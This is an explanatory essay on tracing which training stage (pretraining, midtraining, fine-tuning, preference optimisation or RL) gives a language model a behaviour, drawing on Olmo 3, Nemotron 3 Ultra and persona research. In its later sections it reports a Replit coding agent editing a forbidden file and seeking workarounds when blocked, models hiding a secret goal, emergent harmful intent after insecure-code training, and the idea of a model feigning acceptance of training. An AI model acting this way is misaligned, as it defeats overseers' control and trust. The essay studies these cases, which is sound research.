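# Pretraining or post-training? Working out which stage of training gave a language model its behaviour

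## How language models are trained, and why the stages now overlap

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. When an assistant does something notable, such as refusing a harmless request or deceiving its user, researchers often want to know which stage gave it that behaviour. For some years this looked fairly easy to work out because the stages used very different data, but many developers now use the same kinds of data in several stages.

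### One model through the pipeline

Olmo 3 is a convenient example, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data, the code and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they built it. Their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 7B Think, went through six stages:

| Stage | Amount of data | What the model learns from |
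|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | The next token of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | The next token of a richer mix, with more mathematics, code and instructions |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | The next token of long documents and more of the midtraining mix |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million examples | The next token of model responses to prompts |
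| Preference optimisation | 200,000 prompts | A better and a worse response to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | Scores for the model's own responses |

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. Training then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is

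loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. For Olmo 3 7B it climbed over the first 2,000 steps to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then sank gradually to a tenth of that.

Midtraining uses the same loss on different data. The Olmo team combined its best web text with mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and worked reasoning, much of it written by models. During this stage, the learning rate fell linearly from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to zero. Developers call this decline annealing, and they often save their best data for it. Earlier studies suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search for leaked test questions on midtraining.

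"Midtraining" has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. This phase typically uses less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning, and it includes some general text. If it includes none, they call it continued pretraining.

After midtraining, the Olmo team extended the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, and called the result Olmo 3 Base. A base model is one that has not yet been post-trained, whatever data it has seen, so the name can easily make it sound rawer than it is. In its pure form, a base model only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, shows a small one treating an instruction as a passage to complete.

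Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual remedy. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with the response the model should give, and trains the model on these pairs. For Olmo 3 Think, other reasoning models generated many of the responses, including the long chains of thought that the team wanted Olmo to produce.

Preference optimisation adds a comparison. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and minimises

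loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The Olmo team took its chosen responses from a fairly strong model, Qwen3 32B, and its rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. A development model started with an average benchmark score of 70.3. More SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered that score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

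In reinforcement learning (RL) nobody supplies the response at all. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a checker gives each a reward, and training makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = reward of the response − mean reward of the group

For mathematics, Olmo's checker compares the answer with a reference; for code, it runs tests; for open-ended chat, another language model assigns a grade between 0 and 1. Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the team discards the group. This kind of training therefore can't strengthen a response that the model never produces, and it depends heavily on what earlier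 stages made likely. It can still change a model's behaviour a good deal. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Olmo 3 7B Think scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after RL.

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, show that this order of stages is still in use. They describe a model from the chip maker AMD that was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 100 billion in midtraining. They too use the name "Base" only for the checkpoint after long-context extension, and they release the earlier pretraining and midtraining checkpoints separately.

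### The older division of labour

In a 2026 talk, Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at the company Arcee AI, described how developers used to see these stages (written version in AI Engineer, *The Base Model is Dead*, 2026). In that view, pretraining gave a model broad knowledge, mostly from the web, which supplied roughly 85% of the training mixture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Post-training taught the model to draw on that knowledge usefully, by following a chat format and answering questions. RL shaped how the model conversed more than it added new abilities.

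Zhou and colleagues gave this view its best-known form in 2023, as the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes it as the claim that nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches the model which format to use when answering people. Evidence for this came from researchers who had adapted base models to hard tasks with a handful of examples, changes to only a few parameters, or just a good prompt. However, "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed meaning here. Some critics took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after very little fine-tuning, which is a stronger claim than its defenders need to make.

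More recently, *Represented but misread* (2026) looked inside the models. It compares base models with their post-trained versions and, for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, follows the change through each post-training stage. Its main finding is that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. This partly fits the older view, because the information is there before post-training, but a change in how a model uses that information is deeper than a change of format.

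The older view also implied that if the finished assistant does something the base model does not do when given the same prompts, post-training caused that behaviour. This was a reasonable shortcut for a model like GPT-3. Its pretraining text came from a time when there were few AI assistants to write about and even fewer transcripts of them, so the test nearly amounted to comparing a model that had no assistant training with one that did.

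### Why the inference has weakened

Ettinger and colleagues used data from the same sources at several stages of Olmo 3's training. They put 1.1 billion tokens of SFT data (prompts with model answers) from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project from the Allen Institute, into midtraining. They used Tülu 3's chat and safety prompts again for SFT, with new responses, and 7,129 prompts from its SFT set again in RL. Flan, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, supplied 5 billion tokens for midtraining and 19,660 of the prompts for DPO. The overlap was deliberate, as the team included instructions and reasoning traces in midtraining to "lay groundwork for post-training".

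The early exposure had measurable effects before the SFT stage began. In one experiment, the team ran midtraining twice at equal length, once with the instruction and reasoning data and once without. The model trained with the data scored 50.7 on average, against 48.8 for the other, and 48.7 against 43.1 in mathematics. These scores measure ability, so we can infer little from them about conduct such as refusal. The experiment also did not separate the effect of instructions from that of reasoning traces.

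The format of the midtraining conversations makes this exposure easy to miss. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The Olmo team removed these tokens from the conversations and separated the messages with blank lines, because a model trained with the tokens kept printing them. The printed tokens broke the automatic grading, and the score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49.43 to 0. A version with ordinary text in place of the tokens scored 46.02. Olmo 3 Base was therefore trained on a great many assistant conversations but did not learn the tokens that normally frame them. A researcher who tests it only in the standard chat format may see little sign of an assistant and wrongly conclude that it was never trained on such conversations.

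SFT is the same kind of learning as pretraining. *From Tokens To Agents* explains that it uses the same loss function, next-token prediction, on pairs of instructions and responses. Many developers count only the response tokens towards the loss, but the principle is the same. The same Olmo software runs pretraining, midtraining and SFT, while DPO and RL need separate code. Moving a conversation from SFT to midtraining changes the learning rate, the text around it and perhaps its formatting, but the model still learns from it by raising the probability of the next token.

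Early instruction data may not always have a lasting effect. In the midtraining experiments of Liu and colleagues, code helped with later training on code, and mathematics with later training on mathematics, but the Flan instruction data made almost no difference, even to later fine-tuning on general instructions. Their models had at most 1 billion parameters, Flan made up only 5% of the mix, and they measured prediction loss, so they could have missed a change in behaviour. The result is still a reason not to assume that a behaviour began early merely because the relevant data was there.

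Not all developers mix the stages. Singh points to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pretraining recipe lists three categories of data with "SFT" in their names. But he also describes MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers left out synthetic data and the outputs of other language models, and filtered such material from their web text. The old comparison remains more useful for a model like that. Researchers have to establish case by case what a base model was trained on, and what it means to say that a stage "made" a behaviour.

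### Supplied text or reward

Singh argues that the names "pre-training", "mid-training" and "post-training" are less informative once conversations and records of agents at work can appear anywhere in the training schedule. Instead of relying on them, he would distinguish supervised next-token learning, in which the model learns from sequences that somebody supplies, from reinforcement learning, in which it improves through feedback on its own behaviour.

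Singh writes about how to build better models and says little about tracing behaviours. He thinks that RL became a source of ability in its own right with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and that the job of supervised learning is now to prepare a model for it. The division of computing power has changed too, and he cites an interview with the head of Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory for a roughly equal split between pre-training and post-training.

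The proposal is useful for questions of origin. If an assistant refuses a request in a particular phrase, asking whether the phrase was in text that somebody supplied or whether a reward favoured it is more informative than asking whether it came from "midtraining" or "SFT". The way a model learns from the same data can matter a lot. Olmo got worse when it was trained to predict the next token in Qwen3 32B responses, but improved when DPO contrasted those same responses with weak ones.

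However, DPO does not fit neatly into either of Singh's categories. The model learns by comparing supplied texts, not from its own attempts.

A more serious problem is that discarding the stage names altogether would lose information about when a model saw a text. Liu and colleagues varied when code entered training and what share of the mix it took up, using the same loss function throughout. A high share worked well when code was introduced early, but a lower share was better when it was introduced late, and adding more code did not make up for a late start. If that pattern holds for larger models, timing is part of the explanation of a text's effect. It seems better to record both how the model learned from a text and when in training it saw it.

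### What depends on the answer

If an assistant's unwanted habit comes from SFT examples or a badly designed reward, its developer can correct these and repeat a comparatively short part of training. If it comes from pretraining text, the developer may have to filter trillions of tokens and restart training from the beginning. For the first 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, post-training took about 9 days and everything before it took about 47, on as many as 1,024 GPUs.

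An auditor who assumes that assistant behaviour comes from post-training will inspect the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs and the reward rules. With Olmo, they would miss the billion tokens of assistant conversation in midtraining. They could not check for such data in most other models, because even developers who release their weights usually disclose only some of their pretraining data or none of it, as the Instella-MoE team notes.

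A behaviour's origin also matters because later fine-tuning may not undo what a model learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining text included favourable portrayals of AI remained better aligned than baseline models after identical SFT and DPO.

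## What it means for a training stage to cause a behaviour

The claim "This assistant refuses dangerous requests because of its alignment training" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which requests count as dangerous, which part of the training is meant, or what the assistant would have been like otherwise.

The last gap matters most, because a claim about causes is a comparison with something that did not happen. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, make this comparison explicit. They borrow the idea of potential outcomes from statistics, where the effect of a treatment is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. Here the "treatment" is a training stage S, which they define as a set of updates to the model's weights:

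effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ₛ)

In this formula, γ is some measure of behaviour on an input x, and θ is the finished model's weights. θ₋ₛ is the weights the model would have had if training had skipped only the updates in S. If γ is a refusal rate, the effect is the difference between the two models' refusal rates.

The second model rarely exists, and making it means repeating all the training from the skipped stage onwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the effect without retraining. They work out how far each update moved the weights, use a linear approximation to follow that shift through the later updates, and calculate how much it changes γ at the end. The effect of a stage is then the sum of the effects of its updates. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the sum is inaccurate when two stages have the same effect, as an example below shows.

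A testable version of the opening claim has to name three things:

- **The behaviour and its measure.** This could be the share of 500 harmful prompts, given in the standard chat format, that the model refuses according to a fixed grading rule.
- **The stage or data.** "Alignment training" could mean all of post-training or only the safety examples in SFT.
- **The alternative run.** A researcher could delete the safety examples, which makes training shorter, or replace them with the same number of ordinary examples, which keeps the length but teaches something else.

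The two alternative runs are both valid comparisons, but they measure different effects. Later stages complicate the comparison. A researcher can give two models the same DPO pairs, but in RL each model learns from its own responses. If the two models differ after SFT, they will also learn from different material in RL, so the measured effect of SFT includes the results of that difference. Two runs of the same recipe also differ somewhat by chance, so a gap of a few points between a single pair of runs may not be an effect of the training stage.

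### Created, amplified, selected or left in place

Suppose a researcher has shown that post-training makes a model refuse more often. People might describe this result in several ways, each of which implies something different about the model before post-training.

Post-training *created* refusal if the earlier model did not refuse and nobody could have made it refuse without teaching it how. It *amplified* refusal if the earlier model already refused some of the time under the same conditions. It *selected* refusal if the earlier model could comply, lecture or refuse, depending on who seemed to be speaking, and post-training made refusing the default. All three give a positive effect in the formula above, so a positive effect doesn't show which one happened.

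A developer might also complain that post-training *failed to remove* a behaviour the base model already had, such as a habit of refusing harmless questions. Skipping post-training would not change that habit, so the formula gives an effect of zero. The complaint may still be fair, because the developer is comparing the actual post-training with a better version.

To tell creation from selection, researchers need to know how much help the earlier model needs before it shows the behaviour. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a scale for this. It defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with that model:

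C(task at score δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

The program P must include everything someone adds to the model, whether a prompt, training examples or a change to the weights. For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The unadapted models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 545 bytes is too small to teach a model arithmetic, so this looks like selection.

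The best scores were harder to reach. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, the shortest program that achieved its highest score on the test was about 5 million bits long. After post-training, scores hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. This evidence suggests that pretraining makes good performance possible, while post-training shortens the program needed to achieve it.

These lengths are only upper limits, since someone may find a shorter program. The post-training data also included the training examples for this test. No natural length separates selecting an ability from creating one, but "500 bytes were enough" is still more useful than "the ability was already there". Researchers could in principle measure refusal the same way.

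### When two ingredients do the same job

The following numbers are invented. A developer trains four versions of a model, with and without assistant conversations in the early training text, and with and without post-training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version refuses.

| | No post-training | Post-training | Added by post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early assistant text | 5% | 85% | 80 points |
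| Early assistant text | 45% | 90% | 45 points |
| Added by early text | 40 points | 5 points | |

Post-training adds 80 points to the clean base model but only 45 to the other. Early text adds 40 points without post-training and 5 with it. The difference between the two effects of post-training is the interaction:

interaction = (90 − 45) − (85 − 5) = −35

It is negative because both ingredients teach the model to refuse many of the same requests, and the model can only learn to refuse them once.

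Suppose the developer releases only the versions with early text. A researcher who compares them before and after post-training finds refusal rates of 45% and 90%, and may report that half of the refusals were there already. Another researcher, who retrains the model without early text but with post-training, finds that the rate falls only from 90% to 85%, and may report that early text hardly matters. Both measurements are correct. Because the effects of early text and post-training overlap, they also can't simply be added. Removing both from the full recipe lowers the rate by 85 points, which is more than the sum of removing post-training alone (45 points) and early text alone (5 points).

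Part of the interaction comes from the choice of measure. If the two ingredients' effects on the refusal rate simply added, the model with both would refuse 125% of requests, which is impossible. If each ingredient instead multiplied the odds of a refusal by a fixed factor, the model with both would refuse about 99% of requests. The actual rate of 90% is still lower, but the gap is much smaller.

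People often want a single share for each ingredient, and the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, provides one. It adds the ingredients to the recipe in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

| Order of adding | Early text contributes | Post-training contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Early text, then post-training | 40 | 45 |
| Post-training, then early text | 5 | 80 |
| Average | 22.5 | 62.5 |

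The averages add up to 85 points, the whole rise from 5% to 90%, and the same rule applies to both ingredients. But no actual change to the recipe moves the refusal rate by 62.5 points. A developer considering dropping post-training needs to know whether the refusal rate would fall by 45 or 80 points, and that depends on the base model. The shares can also change if we count SFT and RL as separate ingredients.

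The problem with dividing credit between two ingredients is clearest when they work only together. Suppose the refusal rate is 5% with neither ingredient or just one, and 90% with both. Removing either one from the pair then lowers the rate by the full 85 points, while the Shapley value credits each with 42.5. It would be odd to conclude that each ingredient caused half the increase, since neither has any effect without the other. Reporting the refusal rates for all four combinations avoids this problem.

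### Post-training as a change of format

Researchers disagree about what post-training usually does. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, it mostly selects among behaviours the model learned in pretraining. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *LIMA* and reasoned that if alignment mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, 750 of them from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no RL.

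Human judges then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The 1,000 examples contained no multi-turn conversations, yet the model could hold one, and adding 30 such conversations made it much better at this.

Only 13 of the examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. The finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. That much caution from 13 examples fits the idea that the base model needed little teaching. But Zhou and colleagues report the figure only for the finished model, so we can't tell how many safe responses it would have given without those examples.

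Critics have mostly attacked the claim about abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a handful of examples changed a model's style, but its scores on mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising as they added more examples. They also found that suitable post-training helped models use new knowledge, and called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

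*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much shallow changes alone could achieve by adapting only a base model's output layer. This was enough for safety and reducing toxic language, but it left a gap in mathematics and factual accuracy. In reply, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* showed that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since other methods reach higher scores with shorter programs. The gap may therefore be due more to that method than to a need for deeper changes.

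The hypothesis does seem to hold better for conduct than for hard problems. However, "superficial" describes how little post-training teaches the model, and a change that takes little information can still have a large effect. If a few kilobytes of examples raise the refusal rate from 5% to 85%, post-training has caused an 80-point increase in that base model's refusal rate.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

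In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think that post-training selects more than a format. They argue that a model has to learn to simulate many different people, along with fictional characters and AI systems, to predict text by and about many different people. They call these simulated characters personas. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, including its preferences, beliefs and goals.

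They compare learning from a training example to weighing evidence about who the Assistant is. In its strictest form, which they think is too strong, the idea works like Bayes' rule:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona would give response y to prompt x

Much of the evidence for the persona account comes from training whose effects spread in surprising ways. Researchers who fine-tuned models to write insecure code found that the models also expressed a wish to harm people. Training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. When researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, the wider misconduct did not appear. A format-based account explains little of this difference, because the responses were the same. On the persona account, the request matters because someone who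 writes insecure code unasked is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes it on request is merely following instructions.

Marks and colleagues also point to behaviours that nobody is likely to have rewarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. An internal feature that controls the misconduct learned from narrow training also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this kind of evidence towards pretraining.

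A more general worry is that explanations made after the fact can fit either result. If training on insecure code had caused no wider misconduct, a supporter could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. An explanation is therefore supported by stronger evidence when it predicted the result before the experiment.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested one. If post-trained models enact characters that their base models already know, a base model should be able to recognise the character from its words. Amram gave the post-trained Olmo 3 7B a hidden instruction: it secretly wanted to harm the user, but had no opportunity and should act helpfully. It then answered everyday dilemmas, and Amram filtered out any answer that looked suspicious. The base model scored each remaining answer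 under two descriptions of the assistant:

score = log P(answer | secretly harmful assistant) − log P(answer | ordinary assistant)

Summed over 30 answers, these scores distinguished the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen set of answers from the harmful model scores higher than one from the ordinary model, so guessing gives 0.5. When Amram asked the post-trained model directly which instructions had produced the answers, the AUC was 0.36, and when he asked GPT-4.1, it was 0.48.

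This is good evidence that the base model contains these patterns. Amram also concludes that they come from pretraining, but that does not follow for Olmo 3, whose base model had already learned from many assistant conversations in midtraining. The hidden wish also came from an instruction, so the experiment can't show where a model's default character comes from. And when the models produced only number sequences, the base model could not distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship.

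Studies of models' internals also suggest that the raw material for a persona forms during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, and found that directions from early in pretraining still steer the same traits after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can detect emotional content in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of instruction-tuned ones. The first study's conclusion that pretraining "sets the persona" is too strong for its evidence, though. Researchers can use a direction to make a model more or less sycophantic and still not know how sycophantic the assistant would have been without post-training.

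Some behaviour doesn't fit the persona account well. Models that are good at mathematics have given the answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and meaningless strings of characters can make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's limits. On their view, the model simulates a competent assistant imperfectly, much as an author may give a clever character a mistaken line. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the persona account harder to refute.

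Another experiment shows that post-training can make the Assistant's preferences affect text the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task it prefers and one it avoids. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the result that led to the avoided task 1% of the time. Across many such messages, its base model typically chose the two results about equally often. Other researchers have found a small number of internal features that exist only after post-training, some related to refusal.

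In describing the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a developer's tools, which no earlier character could have known. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers and another in which small models seem to have learned to solve chess puzzles from scratch. They also accept that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no persona.

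They illustrate how hard this might be to notice with an imaginary model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies. Or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who therefore answers honestly. The answers would be the same in both cases.

### Pretraining as a minority influence

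The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, attributes a model's overall alignment mainly to post-training. Its essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the time of Claude 4, calls pretraining "a minority influence". The essay divides post-training into two parts, one that rewards answers matching the developer's values and one that rewards success at tasks such as coding and mathematics.

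The essay's evidence for the first part is Claude. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be, and hardly at all like science fiction robots. It even seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, which most internet text doesn't reflect. Unintended habits such as flattery also seem more likely to come from rewards than from pretraining.

These observations are suggestive, but they describe a finished model, without a comparison run. The persona account can also explain most of them, since it also predicts that post-training will favour a helpful character over a villain. It might even explain the concern for animals, if considerate people in the training text tend to care about animals.

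The AI Futures Project expects long practice at hard tasks to instil a drive to succeed and to gain power, even when the tasks have nothing to do with values. It gives the example of a coding agent at the company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone, then looked for workarounds when Replit blocked its access. The group expects such training to matter more as its share of computing power grows, from between 1% and 10% to about half by 2026. Singh cites an equal split for Xiaomi, which suggests that this forecast was about right for at least one developer. But the group admits that it has no formal argument linking a share of computing power to a share of a model's values.

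One reader objected that post-training may make an assistant flattering, but pretraining determines what else a flatterer does. In literature, extreme flatterers are often false friends, and the reader suspected that this association explains cases of chatbots encouraging people's delusions. Another reader asked whether a model might protect goals it learned in pretraining by pretending to accept its later training. Someone apparently replying for the AI Futures Project conceded that there could be complications, but expected models to become agents mainly through training on tasks, which would mostly replace any earlier goals.

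The first objection is good because it splits a single episode between two stages. It also shows why we need to state the comparison when we use the term "minority influence". In the invented refusal example, early text gets about a quarter of the credit by the Shapley value, but almost none if we measure credit by removing that text from the full recipe. Yet the model already refused at half its final rate before post-training.

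### Where the predictions differ

The three positions partly answer different questions. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about how much a model has to learn in post-training, the persona selection model is about how that learning spreads, and the AI Futures Project's view is about which stage has more weight. Each makes a prediction that the other two do not:

| Position | Distinctive prediction | Evidence against it |
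|---|---|---|
| Superficial alignment hypothesis | A good prompt or a few examples will bring out most of an assistant's abilities from its base model | Important abilities that appear only after a great deal of further training |
| Persona selection model | Training on one narrow behaviour will also bring in other traits of the kind of character who behaves that way | Broad changes in conduct that resemble no character in the pretraining text |
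| AI Futures Project | Ordinary post-training will remove most differences due to pretraining text, and more of them as RL grows | Large differences that survive the same extensive post-training |

*Alignment Pretraining* found that favourable portrayals of AI still had an effect after identical SFT and DPO. This is relevant to the third prediction but doesn't refute it, because a minority influence can still be noticeable, and those models had no long RL stage of the kind the AI Futures Project has in mind.

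An agent like Replit's would be a good test case. If RL has taught the agent to ignore restrictions in coding tasks, the persona selection model predicts that the agent will also become more like a rule-breaker in ordinary conversation, unless the training prompts gave it permission to ignore them. The AI Futures Project would expect the agent to have a growing drive to finish tasks, whether or not it resembles any familiar character. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a short prompt should be enough to get the same behaviour from the base model.

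## Finding out what a base model has already been trained on

If a prompt can get a base model to act like an assistant, the behaviour was available before post-training, but its source is still unknown. The model may have learned it from ordinary human writing, or it may have been trained on millions of answers from other AI assistants. To judge which is more likely, researchers need to know what was in the base model's training data.

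Developers add some assistant-like text on purpose because it raises benchmark scores. Some also arrives unplanned, with the web pages they collect.

### Questions and answers written from web pages

Most web pages don't answer a question someone has just asked, so a developer who wants more answers in the pretraining data can have a language model write questions and answers about the pages. Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to do this. They started with 200 million web texts, about 100 billion tokens, and ran their fine-tuned model on 40 million of them. It wrote about five question-and-answer pairs per text, at about 52 tokens a pair, for a total of 200 million pairs and about 10 billion tokens. Each set of pairs followed the text it was about, and the model being pretrained learned to predict both the text and the pairs.

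The pairs helped a little. Across nine benchmarks, a 500-million-parameter model averaged 46.6 with them and 45.1 without. On one of the nine, the exam-style test MMLU, both models scored about 25, which is what guessing would give. But when Cheng and colleagues put both models through the same instruction tuning, the one that had seen the pairs soon scored higher on MMLU. A researcher who had compared only the two base models on this test would have concluded that the pairs had no effect, and might then have credited all of the later improvement to instruction tuning.

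Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and replaced the web pages altogether. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They collected about 21.5 million queries that people had put to chatbots, search engines and forums, then removed harmful queries and any that overlapped with common benchmarks.
2. A small model turned these queries into about 18 million templates by swapping specific details for descriptions. A template might ask for a comparison of two things without saying which two.
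3. For each web document, a search model picked six templates that the document could both fill in and answer.
4. Another model filled in the details and assembled an answer, copying at least 80% of it from the document.
5. A judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs with a 4 or 5 stayed in.

This produced more than a billion pairs. Patel and colleagues then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the pairs alone and some on the original documents, with the same number of tokens. On MixEval, a collection of benchmark questions, the models trained on 23 billion tokens scored 31.7% with the pairs and 17.8% with the documents. Cheng and colleagues' method scored 19.8%. The models trained on 300 billion tokens scored 33.0% with the pairs and 24.0% with the documents.

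All the tests in this study are questions or requests, so a model trained only on these has an obvious advantage over one trained on documents. Patel and colleagues accept that the document-trained models would probably predict ordinary text better. The test format is a weaker explanation for the advantage over other synthetic methods, since those methods also turn documents into questions and answers.

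All of these count as base models, but some were trained from start to finish on answering requests. If someone released such a model without describing its data, a researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that its helpfulness emerged from web text.

But it probably would not have learned every habit of an assistant. The first step removed harmful queries, and the answers are mostly passages from web pages, so the model would have seen few refusals. Only about 15% of the pairs used templates from the two main collections of chatbot conversations. About half came from a set of search-engine questions and 27% from Reddit. "Instruction data" is a broad label, so an auditor interested in one behaviour has to check whether the data contains examples of it.

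### Post-training data moved forward

Developers can also use fine-tuning data earlier in training. MiniCPM, a small model from 2024, is a well-known early example of adding such data during annealing. The Allen Institute did much the same with the Flan collection for OLMo 1.7 and OLMo 2. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a model has seen a given text, reproduces the list of datasets in OLMo 2's midtraining mix, which gives Flan's size as 17.0 billion tokens. Most of Flan's tasks are academic, so it teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, but not necessarily to chat.

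The amount of data a model saw from a dataset can differ from the dataset's size. The OLMo 2 team drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from the mix. The mathematics data appeared once in the smallest sample, twice in the middle one and four times in the largest. The team also midtrained each model several times on the same data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights. Working out how much instruction data a particular OLMo 2 model learned from therefore requires finding out which samples went into it.

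For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published both the midtraining mix, which the model trained on, and the much larger pool of about 2 trillion tokens from which they built it. A researcher who finds a suspicious transcript in the pool still needs to check whether it is in the mix.

The Allen Institute's amounts of instruction data look small beside those in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). This model has 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for any one token, and it learned from 20 trillion tokens in two phases of pretraining. Data in the style of SFT was there from the first phase:

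| Kind of data | Phase 1 (15 trillion tokens) | Phase 2 (5 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-style: science, engineering and mathematics | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| SFT-style: code | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| SFT-style: general | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Synthetic web text | 32.7% | 26.2% |
| Other text and code | about 53% | about 57% |

The three SFT-style categories make up 14.7% of the first phase and 17.1% of the second. Together they contain about 3 trillion tokens, half as much text as Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on. This total excludes the synthetic web text, which may contain more instruction-like material than its name suggests. Synthetic text in an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Nemotron-CC, included rephrased pages, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs.

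Most of the SFT-style data covers technical subjects, but some concerns moral conduct. NVIDIA took multiple-choice questions about moral situations from SFT data it had released earlier and had a Qwen3 model write out the reasoning for some of them. If a Nemotron model later reasons about right and wrong the way Qwen does, it could have learned this in either pretraining or post-training.

NVIDIA also tested question-and-answer data modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks. Adding this data during 100 billion tokens of further pretraining raised the score on GPQA, a difficult science test, from 30.8 to 41.9. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose only from 64.8 to 66.6. Some of the gain on GPQA may come from practice with the format of the questions. Either way, we can no longer infer from a base model's high score that it learned to answer exam questions just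 from reading the web.

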